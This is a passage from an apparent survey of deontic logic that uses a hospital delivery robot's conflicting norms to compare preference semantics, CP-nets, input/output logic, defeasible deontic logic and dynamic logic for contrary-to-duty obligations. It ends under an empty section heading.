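- Tying each obligation to the facts assumed in deriving it. In an example from *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025), a manager who does not review the budget ought not to submit it, while her obligation to review it still holds under no factual assumption.

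The last of these seems most useful for planning because it preserves both results and shows where each applies, but it doesn't settle which facts the robot may assume.

### Settled facts and open choices

Pigozzi and van der Torre introduce Chisholm's problem with a condition that is "unalterably true". The violation has already happened, and the agent can only choose the best remaining option. A deliberating agent can usually still avoid the violation. At 11:50 the robot is still at the pharmacy and can choose whether to enter the ward.

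Suppose the robot's planner returns the route through the ward, and the robot, predicting that it will enter, adds w to its list of facts. Factual detachment from N3 then yields an obligation to turn off the chime, although the robot has not yet violated anything. If it turns off the chime and the nurse cancels the order, it is outside the ward with its chime off, in violation of N2. Worse, factual detachment from O(w|w) yields Ow, so the robot's plan to break a rule creates an obligation to break it.

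Factual detachment is safe if the condition is settled, meaning that nothing the robot can still do would make it false. Parent reads □p this way, as "p is settled as true". If w is settled, it is true in the same worlds as ⊤, so O(¬c|w) is equivalent to O¬c by Ext. This restricted rule also doesn't conflict with deontic detachment. Once only ward worlds remain, O¬w is false, so the derivation of Oc lacks one of its premises.

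The drawback is that once w is settled, the logic yields Ow and nothing in the model shows that the robot broke N1. Pigozzi and van der Torre describe a similar "drowning problem" in other logics that stop deriving an obligation once the agent has violated it. For an incident report, the hospital would have to evaluate N1 in the model as it stood at 11:50, when the detour was still possible.

Whether something is settled also depends on how one describes the situation. Pigozzi and van der Torre contrast killing someone, which nobody can undo, with building a forbidden fence, which the owner can take down. Once the robot passes the door, it is settled that it has entered the ward, but not that it will stay there, since it can turn round. N1 covers only entering, so a hospital that wants the robot to leave again needs a norm about being in the ward.

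Waiting until the condition is settled before applying the obligation doesn't always work. If Smith robs Jones and ought to be punished for it, the robbery comes first, so representing time explicitly removes the difficulty. But the robot reaches the ward door at 11:52 with its chime on. If O¬c takes effect only once it has entered, it turns the chime off too late.

While planning, the robot should therefore use N3 without detaching an unconditional obligation from it. It can take "I carry out this plan" as the condition p in O(q|p) without adding p to its facts. O(¬c|w) shows that the planner's original route is missing the step of switching off the chime at the door. The corrected plan complies with N3 and so crosses the ward in the best way, but it still violates O¬w, which continues to apply because the robot only supposed w.

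### Ranking worlds and ranking actions

The four worlds in the robot's model correspond exactly to its four options. In general, though, the worlds in a ranking can also differ in facts the agent can't control. We may prefer the sun to shine, but as Pigozzi and van der Torre point out, we don't say that the sun should shine. A simple remedy is to restrict obligations to controllable propositions, those whose truth depends on the agent's choices.

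Their homework example shows that this isn't enough. A pupil would like a good grade and would rather not do any homework:

no homework, good grade > homework, good grade > no homework, bad grade > homework, bad grade

In the best world there is no homework, so by the clause for O the pupil ought not to do it. The same conclusion follows given either a good or a bad grade. But the ranking does not represent the fact that homework, which the pupil controls, causes good grades. A pupil who skips it will probably end up in the third world, with a bad grade, and not the first.

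The robot's model would have the same defect if it contained a world in which the medicine arrives by noon and the robot stays out of the ward. That world would be the best for both the goal and the norms, but no available action leads to it. To derive obligations on actions, we must work out what each action brings about, using something like the planner's Result(a, s), and then compare the actions. This is easy for the robot because each option has one outcome. When an action has several possible outcomes, we also need a rule for handling uncertainty, such as choosing the action with the highest expected utility or the best worst case.

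### Where the ranking comes from

Thomason points out that agents often have to form their preferences by deliberating, rather than just taking them from the environment or from other people. A semantics that starts from a finished ranking leaves out this deliberation and has no separate record of the norms behind the ranking.

Johan van Benthem, Davide Grossi and Fenrong Liu address both problems in *Priority Structures in Deontic Logic* (2014) with a two-level account, in which an ordering of requirements by priority generates the ranking of worlds. In the simplest version, which works like alphabetical order, the better of two worlds is the one that satisfies the most important requirement on which they differ. Ordering the robot's requirements N1, N2, N3 gives the ranking used above. Putting N2 before N1 leaves the best option unchanged but moves the silent detour from second place to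 last, so the robot would go through the ward if the chime were broken. This choice between N1 and N2 is explicit in the priority list but not in the ranking alone.

The two levels also let us distinguish two kinds of change. If the detour closes, the detour worlds drop out and the remaining ones keep their order. If the hospital decides that urgent deliveries take precedence over N1, all four worlds remain but their order changes. A requirement that urgent medicine arrives on time goes to the top of the list, and the best world is now the one where the robot crosses the ward quietly. In SDL, somebody had to delete O¬w by hand to get this effect. Van Benthem and Liu treat changes of information and evaluation together in dynamic logic, which describes how events transform a model.

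A single ranking still doesn't clearly distinguish violations from exceptions. Suppose a new norm requires the robot to enter the ward and raise the alarm if there is a fire. O(w|fire) has the same form as O(¬c|w), yet a robot that enters during a fire has done nothing wrong. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) adds a second ordering that ranks worlds by how normal they are. It counts O(q|p) as true if the most normal worlds with p and ¬q are not at least as good as the most normal worlds with p and q. Worlds with a fire are abnormal, so they don't affect N1 in ordinary conditions. Input/output logic goes further in separating norms from obligations, deriving obligations from an explicit set of rules.

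### CP-nets

Rankings also grow quickly. Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 worlds, which is too many to rank one by one in practice. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, states preferences over many features compactly. It consists of a graph and a small table of preferences for each feature. An arrow from one feature to another means that preferences about the second depend on the first. In Thomason's example, a farmer prefers to plant wheat if its price will be high and prefers not to otherwise. The graph therefore has an arrow from the price of wheat to planting, but none from the price of lumber, which doesn't affect this preference.

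Each preference holds other things being equal, which means that it compares outcomes differing in one feature only. Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets*, translate norms into such preferences and prove that any set with the structure of N1 to N3 yields a consistent CP-net. The robot's has two features, ward and chime, and an arrow from ward to chime:

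- Ward: staying out is better than entering.
- Chime: if the robot stays out, on is better than off; if it enters, off is better than on.

Changing one feature at a time gives a chain of three comparisons. The detour with the chime on is better than the detour with it off, which is better than the ward with it off, which is better than the ward with it on. This is the original ranking, including the order of the two middle options, which the best-worlds semantics left open. The CP-net determines that order because N1 now means that staying out is better whether the chime is on or off. This is stronger than "the robot stays out in the best worlds", but it is probably what a hospital means by N1.

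CP-nets can also distinguish explicit permission from permission that comes only from the absence of a rule. Calegari and colleagues imagine a town whose rules let residents have a cat or not, but don't mention bobcats. The outcomes with and without a cat are equally good, while those with and without a bobcat are incomparable. An agent could use this difference to decide when to ask before acting.

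Deciding whether one outcome is better than another is computationally hard in general, but if the features are yes-or-no and their graph is a tree, the time needed grows only linearly with the number of features. Obligations in the language also can't require a disjunction, such as "use the lift or the stairs".

The robot's main conflict shows a more serious limit. Suppose we add a feature for delivery by noon, with on time better than late. The two serious options, crossing the ward quietly and taking the detour with the chime on, now differ in both ward and delivery. No sequence of improvements leads from either to the other, so they are incomparable. Calegari and colleagues suggest that one can often remove such incomparability by making one feature depend on another. Putting delivery first in this way would require that, whenever the medicine is late, the hospital not mind the robot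 entering the ward, which is absurd. The robot needs a statement of how much each feature matters, which Thomason notes that extensions of CP-nets provide to a limited extent.

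## Deriving obligations from explicit rules

Preference models and CP-nets turn the hospital's norms into a ranking and derive the robot's obligations from it. Another family of systems leaves the norms as the hospital wrote them and computes the obligations directly from those norms and the facts. Hansen, Pigozzi and van der Torre (2007), in *Ten Philosophical Problems in Deontic Logic*, argue that a semantics for deontic logic should start from norms rather than ideal worlds. Part of the motivation is an old doubt about whether norms can have a logic at all.

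### Jørgensen's dilemma

In 1937 the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen questioned whether norms can take part in logical inference. Logicians usually call an inference valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. But a norm such as "do not enter the ward" is neither true nor false, so it can't be a premise or a conclusion of such an inference, and strictly speaking it can't contradict another norm. Goranko's *How deontic logic ought to be* presents this as a dilemma. Either logical consequence depends on truth and there is no logic of norms, or there is a logic of norms and consequence in it depends on something other than truth.

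Von Wright chose the second option because he thought logic has "a wider reach than truth". He later came to think that a logic of norms was impossible, and then returned to his first view. Many deontic logicians avoid the problem by studying normative propositions, which do have truth values. In Goranko's example, "Parking here is forbidden" expresses a norm when a parking attendant says it and a normative proposition when a well-informed passer-by says it.

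Pigozzi and van der Torre find this solution incomplete, because the truth of a normative proposition depends on norms that the usual models leave out. Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, includes the norms in its semantics as rules that are neither true nor false. *What is Input/Output Logic?* (Makinson and van der Torre 2003) gives this as the logic's main motivation. Classical logic still determines what follows from the facts and what follows from the obligations, but the rules determine which obligations arise from the facts.

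### Input/output logic

A norm is a pair (a, x) of propositional formulas, read as "if a is the case, x ought to be the case". With w for "the robot enters the ward", c for "the chime is on" and ⊤ for a tautology, the robot's norms are:

- N1 = (⊤, ¬w)
- N2 = (¬w, c)
- N3 = (w, ¬c)

An output operation takes a set of norms N and a set of facts A and returns a set of formulas, out(N, A). Ox is then true if and only if x belongs to that set. The simplest operation is simple-minded output:

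out₁(N, A) = Cn(N(Cn(A)))

Here Cn(A) is everything that follows logically from A, and N(B) is the set of contents of every norm whose condition is in B. To compute out₁, we work out what follows from the facts, collect the contents of the norms these consequences trigger, and add whatever follows from those contents.

Simple-minded output (out₁) doesn't support reasoning by cases. Suppose the robot knows only that it is in the children's ward or the surgical ward, and each ward has a norm requiring silence. Neither norm's condition follows from what the robot knows, so out₁ yields no obligation. A stronger operation, basic output (out₂), applies the norms to each case separately and yields the obligation to be silent.

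Reusable output adds deontic detachment by treating obligations as further inputs:

out₃(N, A) = ⋂{Cn(N(B)) : A ⊆ B = Cn(B) ⊇ N(B)}

Each B contains the facts, everything that follows from its own members, and the content of every norm it triggers. Makinson illustrates the benefit with instructions for preparing a manuscript. If the text area is 25 by 15 cm, the main font must be 12 points, and if the main font is 12 points, the references must be in 10 points. An author who knows only the text area should be able to work out both font sizes. Reusable output yields both, whereas out₁ yields only the first.

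None of these operations automatically copies the facts into the output, so the fact that the robot is in the ward doesn't create an obligation to be there. In the preference semantics, by contrast, O(w|w) is a theorem. As long as w is possible, this rules out O(¬w|w), so the obligation to stay out doesn't hold given that the robot is in the ward, which is the condition that violates it. In their 2017 survey of detachment in the Journal of Applied Logics, Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre object to the theorem for this reason.

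### The robot after it has entered

The operations give different results once the robot has broken N1.

| Operation | No facts yet | Fact: the robot has entered |
|---|---|---|
| Simple-minded output | Stay out | Stay out; chime off |
| Reusable output | Stay out; chime on | Inconsistent |
| Constrained reusable output | Stay out; chime on | Chime off |

Simple-minded output triggers N1, which has no real condition, and N3, whose condition is now a fact. It does not trigger N2 because the robot has not stayed out. Reusable output is inconsistent because B must contain both the fact w and the obligation ¬w. Everything follows from a contradiction, so B triggers all three norms, and N2 and N3 then require the chime to be both on and off.

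Makinson and van der Torre's repair, in *Constraints for Input/Output Logics* (2001), is to remove norms until the output is consistent with a set of constraints C, which usually contains the facts:

maxfamily(N, A, C) = the largest subsets N′ of N for which out(N′, A) ∪ C is consistent

"Largest" means that adding any other norm would break consistency. If A and C are both {w}, N1 must be left out because its content contradicts w. N2 and N3 can both stay, and only N3 applies, so the output is ¬c. Most people expect the same obligation in Chisholm's example.

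*A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (Steen, 2025) automates these calculations in a program called rio, which reduces them to propositional satisfiability. Earlier procedures test whether a given formula is in the output, whereas rio returns a finite list of formulas from which the whole output follows. Steen argues that an agent in a new situation needs this list, because otherwise it would have to guess its obligations one at a time and might miss an important one. Single tests are more useful afterwards, for checking possible actions, but they are still hard to compute. Testing a formula is coNP-complete without constraints, and adding constraints raises the problem to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a standard scale of computational difficulty.

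### The drowning problem

The constrained calculation is consistent because it removes the norm the robot has violated. *A geometrical view of I/O logic* (2019) describes this as the standard way to handle contrary-to-duty norms in input/output logic. Deontic logicians say that the removed obligation "drowns". Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot discussed this problem in 1996, before it had that name, using the example of a holiday cottage whose regulations forbid a fence. If the owner puts up a fence and the logic therefore no longer yields "there should be no fence", it cannot express that the owner has broken a rule.

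Drowning is a worse problem for an agent that has to act than for an inspector, because the agent loses its reason to undo the violation. N1 covers only entering, so suppose the hospital adds a norm against being in the ward, (⊤, ¬i), where i means "the robot is in the ward". Once the robot is inside, i is a fact, so the constrained calculation removes the new norm as well. The robot turns off its chime but has no obligation to leave, even though it can.

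The problem comes partly from the choice of constraints. The definition separates the facts A from the constraints C, so we can put both w and i in A but only w in C, because only the entry can no longer be changed. Constrained simple-minded output then gives ¬c and ¬i, so the robot should be quiet and get out. N1 still drowns, and someone has to specify which facts are settled. This fix also fails for reusable output, which would again combine the fact i with the obligation ¬i.

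Simple-minded output without constraints avoids drowning, so the robot in the ward keeps both "stay out" and "chime off". But this system can't chain norms, and it keeps N1 in force even when a fire gives the robot a legitimate reason to enter.

### Exceptions and violations

The cottage regulations are a standard test of whether a logic can tell these situations apart. The Journal of Applied Logics survey uses a version with a dog:

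- There must be no fence.
- If there is a fence, it must be a white one.
- If there is a dog, there must be a white fence.

A fence without a dog is a violation, so the obligation to have no fence should still be derivable. If there is a dog, the fence is an exception to the first regulation, and an owner with a white fence has done nothing wrong.

The obvious approach is to let the more specific of two conflicting norms win. This handles the dog correctly, but it also lets the second regulation override the first, because "if there is a fence" is more specific than no condition at all. Building a forbidden fence would then cancel the ban on fences. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* avoids this by requiring three conditions before a norm (b, y) overrides a norm (a, x):

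1. x and y can't both hold, given the fixed background information.
2. b implies a, but a doesn't imply b.
3. x and b can both hold.

Under the third condition, only the dog regulation creates an exception, because having no fence is compatible with having a dog but not with having a fence. In the hospital, a norm requiring the robot to enter during a fire overrides N1, since the robot can stay out during a fire. "If you enter, enter quietly" doesn't override N1, because the robot can't both enter and stay out.

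An exception can also lapse. Suppose you may not take a child's unattended bicycle, but if a neighbour collapses and the nearest phone is a block away, you should take it to go and call for help. If you aren't going to call for help, the ban applies again. Likewise, a robot that must enter during a fire to raise the alarm may not enter if it isn't going to raise it. The survey calls this reinstatement. It reports van der Torre and Yao-Hua Tan's view that reinstatement holds for prima facie obligations, which apply unless a weightier one overrides them, but not for obligations in general.

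John Horty uses table manners to illustrate a problem that exceptions cause for the preference semantics. You ought not to eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you ought to. If nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds, and everybody does in the best asparagus worlds, no asparagus world can be among the best. The semantics therefore absurdly implies that you ought not to be served asparagus.

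Yet the same inference is reasonable in another of the survey's examples. Someone has promised to attend a birthday party but doesn't want to stay, so she leaves her coffee machine on and later rushes home to prevent a disaster. She was wrong to create the emergency. A robot that could set off the fire alarm could get into the ward in a similar way. A system with explicit rules doesn't have to build in either answer, because the hospital can add a norm against false alarms without forbidding every circumstance that triggers an exception.

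### Defeasible deontic logic

In practice, a system also needs to apply exceptions quickly. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses defeasible deontic logic for this purpose. It has three kinds of rule:

- Strict rules (x → y) have no exceptions.
- Defeasible rules (x ⇒ y) hold unless there is evidence to the contrary.
- Defeaters (x ⇝ y) can block a contrary conclusion but can't establish one of their own.

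A theory is a tuple ⟨F, R_O, R_C, >⟩. F contains the facts, R_O the regulative rules, R_C the constitutive rules, and > is a superiority relation that settles conflicts between rules. An obligation is defeasibly provable if some applicable rule supports it and no undefeated rule opposes it.

Neufeld illustrates each kind of rule with a traffic example, in which drivers must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. The prohibition is a defeasible rule. A strict constitutive rule makes turning right count as proceeding, so the prohibition covers it. The permission is a defeater because it should lift the prohibition without obliging anyone to turn right.

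For the cottage, we can write four defeasible rules for obligations and rank the third above the first:

- r1: ⇒ no fence
- r2: fence ⇒ white
- r3: dog ⇒ fence
- r4: dog ⇒ white

If the only fact is that there is a fence, the logic derives the obligations "no fence" and "white". The fence doesn't defeat r1, because the logic separates factual conclusions from obligations, and only a rule about what ought to be the case can oppose r1. We can therefore detect the violation by comparing the obligation "no fence" with the fact that there is a fence. If there is also a dog, r3 applies and defeats r1. There must now be a fence, and it must be white, so a white fence violates neither obligation.

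The same treatment gives the robot in the ward both "stay out" and "chime off", so the obligation to stay out does not drown. A rule for fires, ranked above N1, would remove "stay out" only during a fire.

These conclusions can be computed in linear time, a large advantage over constrained input/output logic. The theorem prover SPINdle computes them, and Neufeld uses it in a "normative supervisor" that checks a learning agent's actions against its norms. The speed comes with a restricted language. The conclusion of a rule must be a literal (a single proposition or its negation), so an obligation to use the lift or the stairs has no direct translation. Somebody must also supply the superiority relation. If two defeasible rules conflict and neither is superior, each blocks the other and the logic derives neither obligation. An agent that receives only the derived obligations could wrongly conclude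 that it is free to choose.

### Aggregative detachment and default rules

Two other systems keep more of the obligations that constrained output discards, but each gives up something else. *Aggregative Deontic Detachment for Normative Reasoning* (Parent and van der Torre, 2014) changes how obligations combine. Ordinary deontic detachment derives Oy from Ox and O(y|x), whereas the paper's rule derives only O(x ∧ y).

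An example from the philosopher John Broome motivates the change. In it, you ought to exercise hard every day, and if you do, you ought to eat heartily. It doesn't seem to follow that you ought to eat heartily, because a person who never exercises has no such obligation. It does follow that you ought to both exercise hard and eat heartily.

The robot's combined obligation, O(¬w ∧ c), remains in force after it enters the ward, alongside O¬w and O¬c. Parent and van der Torre count this as an advantage. In one of their examples, a man ought to attend a meeting on 5 August and ought to send a note on 2 August if and only if he will be absent. On 2 August he does not intend to go. The logic should still imply that he ought to change his mind, send no note and attend, which it could not do if it had dropped the violated obligation.

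The system must drop weakening, the rule that derives Oy from Ox whenever y follows from x, because weakening would bring back ordinary deontic detachment. Dropping it also removes Ross's paradox. The robot's output in the ward contains a contradiction, formed by combining the contents of all three norms, but without weakening this no longer makes everything obligatory.

However, the loss can matter for checking compliance. If one norm requires the robot to lock the medicine drawer and log the delivery, the logic doesn't derive a separate obligation to log the delivery, so a monitor that looks for that obligation won't find it.

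*A logic for default deontic reasoning* gives each norm its own constraints, which list what would stop it from applying, whereas constrained input/output logic applies one set of constraints to all norms. For example, a man who prays ought to wear tefillin, unless it is night. A norm's condition can be factual ("if the robot stays out") or deontic ("if the robot ought to stay out"), so whoever writes the norm can choose factual or deontic detachment case by case.

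The system applies as many norms as it consistently can. When there are several ways to do this, it is credulous, which means it accepts any obligation that results from at least one of them. Piazza and Sabatini, who developed the system, defend this by arguing that a sceptical agent would rule out viable obligations too early. But the robot may then derive an obligation to enter from one way of applying the norms and an obligation to stay out from another.

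Credulity in this system also means that adding a norm never removes an obligation that was derivable before. If the hospital only adds a norm for fires, the robot can still derive "stay out" during a fire. To prevent this, the hospital has to add "unless there is a fire" to N1's constraints. Every exception is then visible in the norm it applies to, but a large hospital would have to revise many old norms whenever it adopted a new one.

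### When obligations still conflict

Norms can also conflict without a violation or an exception. Suppose one hospital committee adopted N1, another adopted (u, w), "if a delivery is urgent, enter the ward", and neither has authority over the other. When a delivery is urgent, constrained reusable output gives two largest consistent sets of norms. The set containing N1 yields "stay out, chime on", and the set containing the new norm yields "enter, chime off".

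Steen gives two ways to combine such results. Credulous output accepts everything in either set, so the robot ought to enter and also ought to stay out. Sceptical output accepts only what follows from both sets, so the robot is obliged to have its chime on if it stays out and off if it enters. This tells the robot how to set its chime in either case, but not whether to enter.

The sceptical answer can be even less informative. In an example of Makinson's, Bob should be invited to dinner if Alice is, Carol should be invited if Bob is, and Alice should not be invited if Carol is. Alice has been invited. Dropping any one of the three norms restores consistency with that fact, and the output then requires inviting Bob and Carol, only Bob, or nobody, depending on which norm is dropped. Under the sceptical answer, the host therefore has no obligation to invite anyone, although Makinson's intuition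 is that both Bob and Carol should be invited.

Ranking the norms helps, but there are several ways to use a ranking. In an example of Horty's, a priest orders the heating on, a bishop orders the window open, and a cardinal orders that the window be closed if the heating is on. The cardinal ranks highest and the priest lowest. The Journal of Applied Logics survey describes three results that different methods produce:

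- Heating on and window open, which violates the cardinal's order.
- Heating on and window closed, where obeying the priest triggers the order that cancels the bishop's.
- Window open, with no obligation to turn on the heating, which keeps the cardinal's order from applying but ignores the priest's.

A medical case in the survey shows why the choice of method matters. The strongest norm requires keeping a patient's white blood cell count at a safe level during chemotherapy. A weaker norm calls for chemotherapy, and the weakest calls for withholding it. If we compare only the two norms that directly conflict, we choose chemotherapy. But if the count can't be kept safe, giving chemotherapy would violate the strongest norm, so doctors postpone it. To reach the doctors' conclusion, the system has to consider whether complying with one norm would trigger another.

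In the robot's original predicament, its three norms don't conflict with one another before it enters, and every system described here that chains norms derives an obligation to take the detour with the chime on. The norms conflict with the robot's delivery goal, which these systems leave out, as standard deontic logic did. At 11:50 the robot therefore has a list of obligations but still has to decide whether to follow them.

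## Obligations on actions in dynamic logic and the situation calculus

The robot's obligations have so far been about propositions, such as "the chime is on". To comply, the robot has to perform actions in some order, and N3 doesn't specify whether it should mute its chime before, during or after its entry. In *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems*, Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum argue that what ought to be the case and what an agent ought to do need different logics, because the first concerns ideal states and the second ideal behaviour. For what an agent ought to do, they use dynamic logic, which computer scientists developed to reason about programs.

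### Dynamic logic

Dynamic logic treats an action as a set of possible moves between states. Each action α has a relation R_α, where R_α(s, t) means that doing α in state s can lead to state t. The formula [α]p, "after every run of α, p holds", is true at s if and only if p is true at every t such that R_α(s, t). The formula ⟨α⟩p requires only that p be true at at least one such t.

Programs combine simpler actions:

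- Sequence, α; β, means α followed by β. [α; β]p is equivalent to [α][β]p.
- Choice, α ∪ β, means doing one or the other. [α ∪ β]p is equivalent to [α]p ∧ [β]p.
- A test, φ?, changes nothing and lets the program continue only if φ is true. [φ?]p is equivalent to φ → p.

In dynamic logic, "Mute the chime if the patients are asleep, and otherwise carry on" is written (asleep?; mute) ∪ (¬asleep?; continue). To express norms, Meyer and his colleagues add α & β, which means doing α and β at once, and −α, which means not doing α.

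### Meyer's reduction

In 1958 Alan Ross Anderson proposed defining obligation with a constant V, which means that a violation has occurred. On his account p is obligatory if its falsity necessarily implies V. John-Jules Meyer's 1988 system, PDeL, defines the deontic notions by where actions lead:

- Fα (α is forbidden) is [α]V.
- Pα (α is permitted) is ¬Fα, which is equivalent to ⟨α⟩¬V.
- Oα (α is obligatory) is F(−α), that is, [−α]V.

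N1 and N3 become F(enter) and [enter]O(mute). Meyer and colleagues give an example with the same form, in which you must not go, but if you go, you must close the door afterwards.

The two formulas are consistent because both hold at state s₀ of a small model. The robot starts in s₀, where V is false. Entering takes it to s₁, where V is true, so F(enter) holds at s₀. From s₁, muting leads to a state without V, and every other action leads to a state with V, so O(mute) holds at s₁ and [enter]O(mute) holds at s₀. The duty to stay out applies before the robot enters and the duty to mute applies afterward, so they never conflict in the same state.

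PDeL can also express N2. If the robot must stay out, must sound its chime after staying out and must not sound it after entering, PDeL yields O(stay out; sound chime). This obligation covers the whole sequence, much like the combined obligation O(¬w ∧ c) in Parent and van der Torre's aggregative system. If the robot enters, PDeL yields a violation and a prohibition on sounding the chime.

One of Chisholm's original four sentences has no translation in PDeL, which can express what would hold if the robot entered but not that it actually enters. This suits a planner, which shouldn't treat its own predicted violation as a fact.

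### When no step separates the duties

The forward version, where muting follows entering, allows the robot to enter with its chime sounding. A hospital with sleeping patients would want the robot to enter quietly, or to mute first.

"Enter quietly" puts both duties into a single action, as in a puzzle from the philosopher James Forrester in which one must not murder, but a murderer ought to murder gently. The obvious translation, O(−enter ∪ enter quietly), amounts to forbidding noisy entry. This already follows from F(enter), because noisy entry is a way of entering, so N3 becomes redundant, as it did in one of the translations into standard deontic logic.

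Meyer and colleagues remedy this by giving each norm its own violation constant. F₁(enter) and F₂(enter & −quiet) are independent, and a noisy entry leads to V₁ ∧ V₂, while a quiet one leads only to V₁. This resembles the separate operators for primary and secondary obligations that Pigozzi and van der Torre criticised, but here the index can identify a norm instead of its rank, so repealing N1 would not require relabelling N3.

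The "mute first" case follows Chisholm's original example, in which the man should announce his visit before setting out. PDeL has no operator for "before", so its best translation forbids a sequence, F₃(−mute; enter). Meyer and colleagues admit that something closer to the English would be better. PDeL also cannot express norms about states, such as "There should be no error, and if there is an error, there should be a warning", which mentions no action that could separate the two duties. For such cases, Meyer and colleagues use a different logic with several indexed obligation operators.

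### What counts as not doing something

Every obligation in PDeL depends on −α, which is hard to define. Letting −α connect all the pairs of states that α doesn't connect causes two problems. If the lift and the stairs lead to the same state, a robot that takes the stairs would not count as not taking the lift. The definition also connects states that no action connects. In *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, Claßen and Delgrande note that a similar definition in their own formalism would let an agent travel back in time by not eating a pizza.

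A robot that goes to the ward door and turns back has not performed the sequence "go to the door, then cross". Meyer therefore defines −(α; β) as −α ∪ (α; −β), which means either doing something other than α, or doing α and then something other than β. A sequence is then obligatory exactly when its first part is obligatory and, once that is done, the second is too. Heinrich Wansing instead equates refraining from a sequence with refraining from every part of it, which Jan Broersen considers too strong in many contexts.

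Meyer's definition needs an elaborate semantics. An action denotes a set of infinite sequences of steps, and "mute" denotes every sequence whose first step includes muting. V is checked at the end of a sequence's significant part, which is the shortest initial part after which anything may happen. This rule breaks the usual law for choice. "Mute or don't mute" covers every sequence, so its significant part is empty and no time passes, although muting and not muting may each take a minute.

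Leaving out this complication also causes problems, as Meyer explains in *Deontic Dynamic Logic* in reply to a critic, A. J. J. Anglberger. In the algebra of actions, "enter" equals "enter, or enter and then leave". If equal actions are interchangeable, then whenever entering is forbidden, so is entering and then leaving, regardless of how leaving affects the violation. If conflicting obligations are also banned, no possible action can be forbidden. Meyer replies that PDeL doesn't treat equal actions as interchangeable, but he calls the full logic intricate and notes that later work often allows negation only for atomic actions. This restriction matters little for the robot, because its planner can treat "not entering" as a choice among the other actions on its list.

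### Ross's paradox and free-choice permission

Ross's paradox still arises in PDeL. An agent that neither mails nor burns the letter has not mailed it, so if not mailing it leads to a violation, doing neither also leads to one. O(mail) therefore implies O(mail ∪ burn).

Permission behaves the same way. If the robot may take the detour, PDeL implies that it may "take the detour or enter the ward". In ordinary English, this would mean the robot may choose either action, a reading called free-choice permission. Meyer and colleagues regard such results as harmless once designers stop reading ∪ as the English "or". However, a nurse who reads the robot's list of permissions might still read it that way.

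A stronger permission operator, Pₛα = [α]¬V, requires every way of doing α to be free of violations. Pₛ(α ∪ β) holds exactly when Pₛα and Pₛβ both do. But Pₛα also implies Pₛ(α & β), so permission to fire a gun extends to firing it while aiming at the president. In the robot's case, N2 makes a silent detour a violation, so the detour is not strongly permitted, and only the detour with the chime on can be. Meyer and his colleagues restrict strong permission to a context, a stated set of ways to perform the action, which means someone has to list the acceptable ways.

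According to van der Meyden (1990), applications such as legal information systems need to express both free-choice permission and the mere absence of a prohibition. *The Dynamic Logic of Permission* gives a complete set of axioms for a logic that can express both. *Alternative Reductions for Dynamic Deontic Logics* considers two definitions of a forbidden action: every run leads to a violation, as in Meyer's definition, or at least one run does. Neither seems to work on its own, as both produce implausible theorems. The first permits an action that nearly always causes harm, as long as it can end well, while the second forbids an action that carries even a tiny risk. Neither definition uses probabilities. Deontic Action Model Logic was built for such uncertain outcomes.

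Edgar Avendaño-Mejía and Yolanda Torres-Falcón take another approach to Ross's paradox in the volume edited by Liu and colleagues. Following Krister Segerberg, they separate a norm's validity, which reflects the will of an authority, from its satisfaction, which depends on what people do. Whoever mails the letter also satisfies "mail it or burn it", but it doesn't follow that anyone gave that order.

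### Violations of states and violations of steps

V is true or false of states, so Meyer's original definitions classify an action only by the state it ends in. If a violation can never be cleared, then after the robot enters, every action, including muting the chime, ends in a state where V is true and is therefore both forbidden and obligatory. Separate constants help here too, because V₁ can stay true after the entry while O₃(mute) depends only on whether V₃, the violation for noise, becomes true.

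Frank Dignum, Meyer and Roel Wieringa refined the analysis in 1994 by comparing the states before and after an action. An action makes things worse if it leads from a state without a violation to one with a violation, and better if it removes a violation. It is indifferent if it doesn't change whether there is a violation. A robot already in the ward then has a reason to leave rather than move from bed to bed.

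If leaving does clear the violation, however, the end-state view is too lenient. PDeL makes the following formula valid:

⟨α⟩Pβ → P(α; β)

Van der Meyden objects to the inference that if it can be permissible to open a door after killing the president, then it is permissible to kill the president and open the door. He labels individual transitions as permitted, or "green", and counts a sequence as green only if all its transitions are. Under this rule, a robot that takes a short cut through the ward commits a violation even though it ends up outside.

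Marek Sergot and Craven colour both states and transitions green or red, and require that a green transition from a green state always end in a green state. If being in the ward is a red state and being outside is a green one, the step into the ward must be red, but the step out can be green. The hospital can report the red step as an incident, and the red state gives the robot a reason to leave. Constrained input/output logic removes the violated norm, so it loses both the incident and the reason to leave.

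### From what ought to be to what ought to be done

Many hospital rules are about states, so the robot has to work out which actions they forbid. Meyer and colleagues combine rules about states with rules about actions by using the same violation constants for both. They read Oᵢp as □(¬p → Vᵢ), "in every state where p is false, there is a violation of norm i", and Fᵢα as [α]Vᵢ, "after α, there is always a violation of norm i". If doing α always makes p false, then Oᵢp implies that norm i forbids α.

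Let i mean "the robot is in the ward", and suppose that the robot ought not to be there. Every i-state is then a violation state. Entering brings about i, so it leads to a violation and F(enter) follows. If the robot is already inside and doesn't leave, i stays true, so not leaving leads to a violation and O(leave) follows. Meyer and colleagues derive an obligation to deposit money from a rule against negative bank balances in the same way. The method doesn't show that leaving is permitted, because the robot might violate the same norm some other way.

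Their main example comes from overseas trade. A seller hands goods to a carrier and receives a bill of lading, a document that proves ownership. The derivation runs:

1. It ought to be that if the carrier has the goods, the seller has the bill. Any state where the carrier has the goods and the seller lacks the bill is thus a violation.
2. Handing over the goods gives them to the carrier.
3. If the seller lacks the bill and the carrier doesn't hand it over, the seller still lacks it.
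4. So as long as the seller lacks the bill, handing over the goods without receiving it at the same time is forbidden.

Step 3 is a persistence assumption of the kind behind the frame problem. Later in the procedure, the seller must send the bill to a bank, yet sending it without getting paid creates a forbidden state. With separate violation constants, the logic can express both, so a trading agent could infer that it must send the bill and must not let the transaction stop before payment.

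### Ranking the executions of a program

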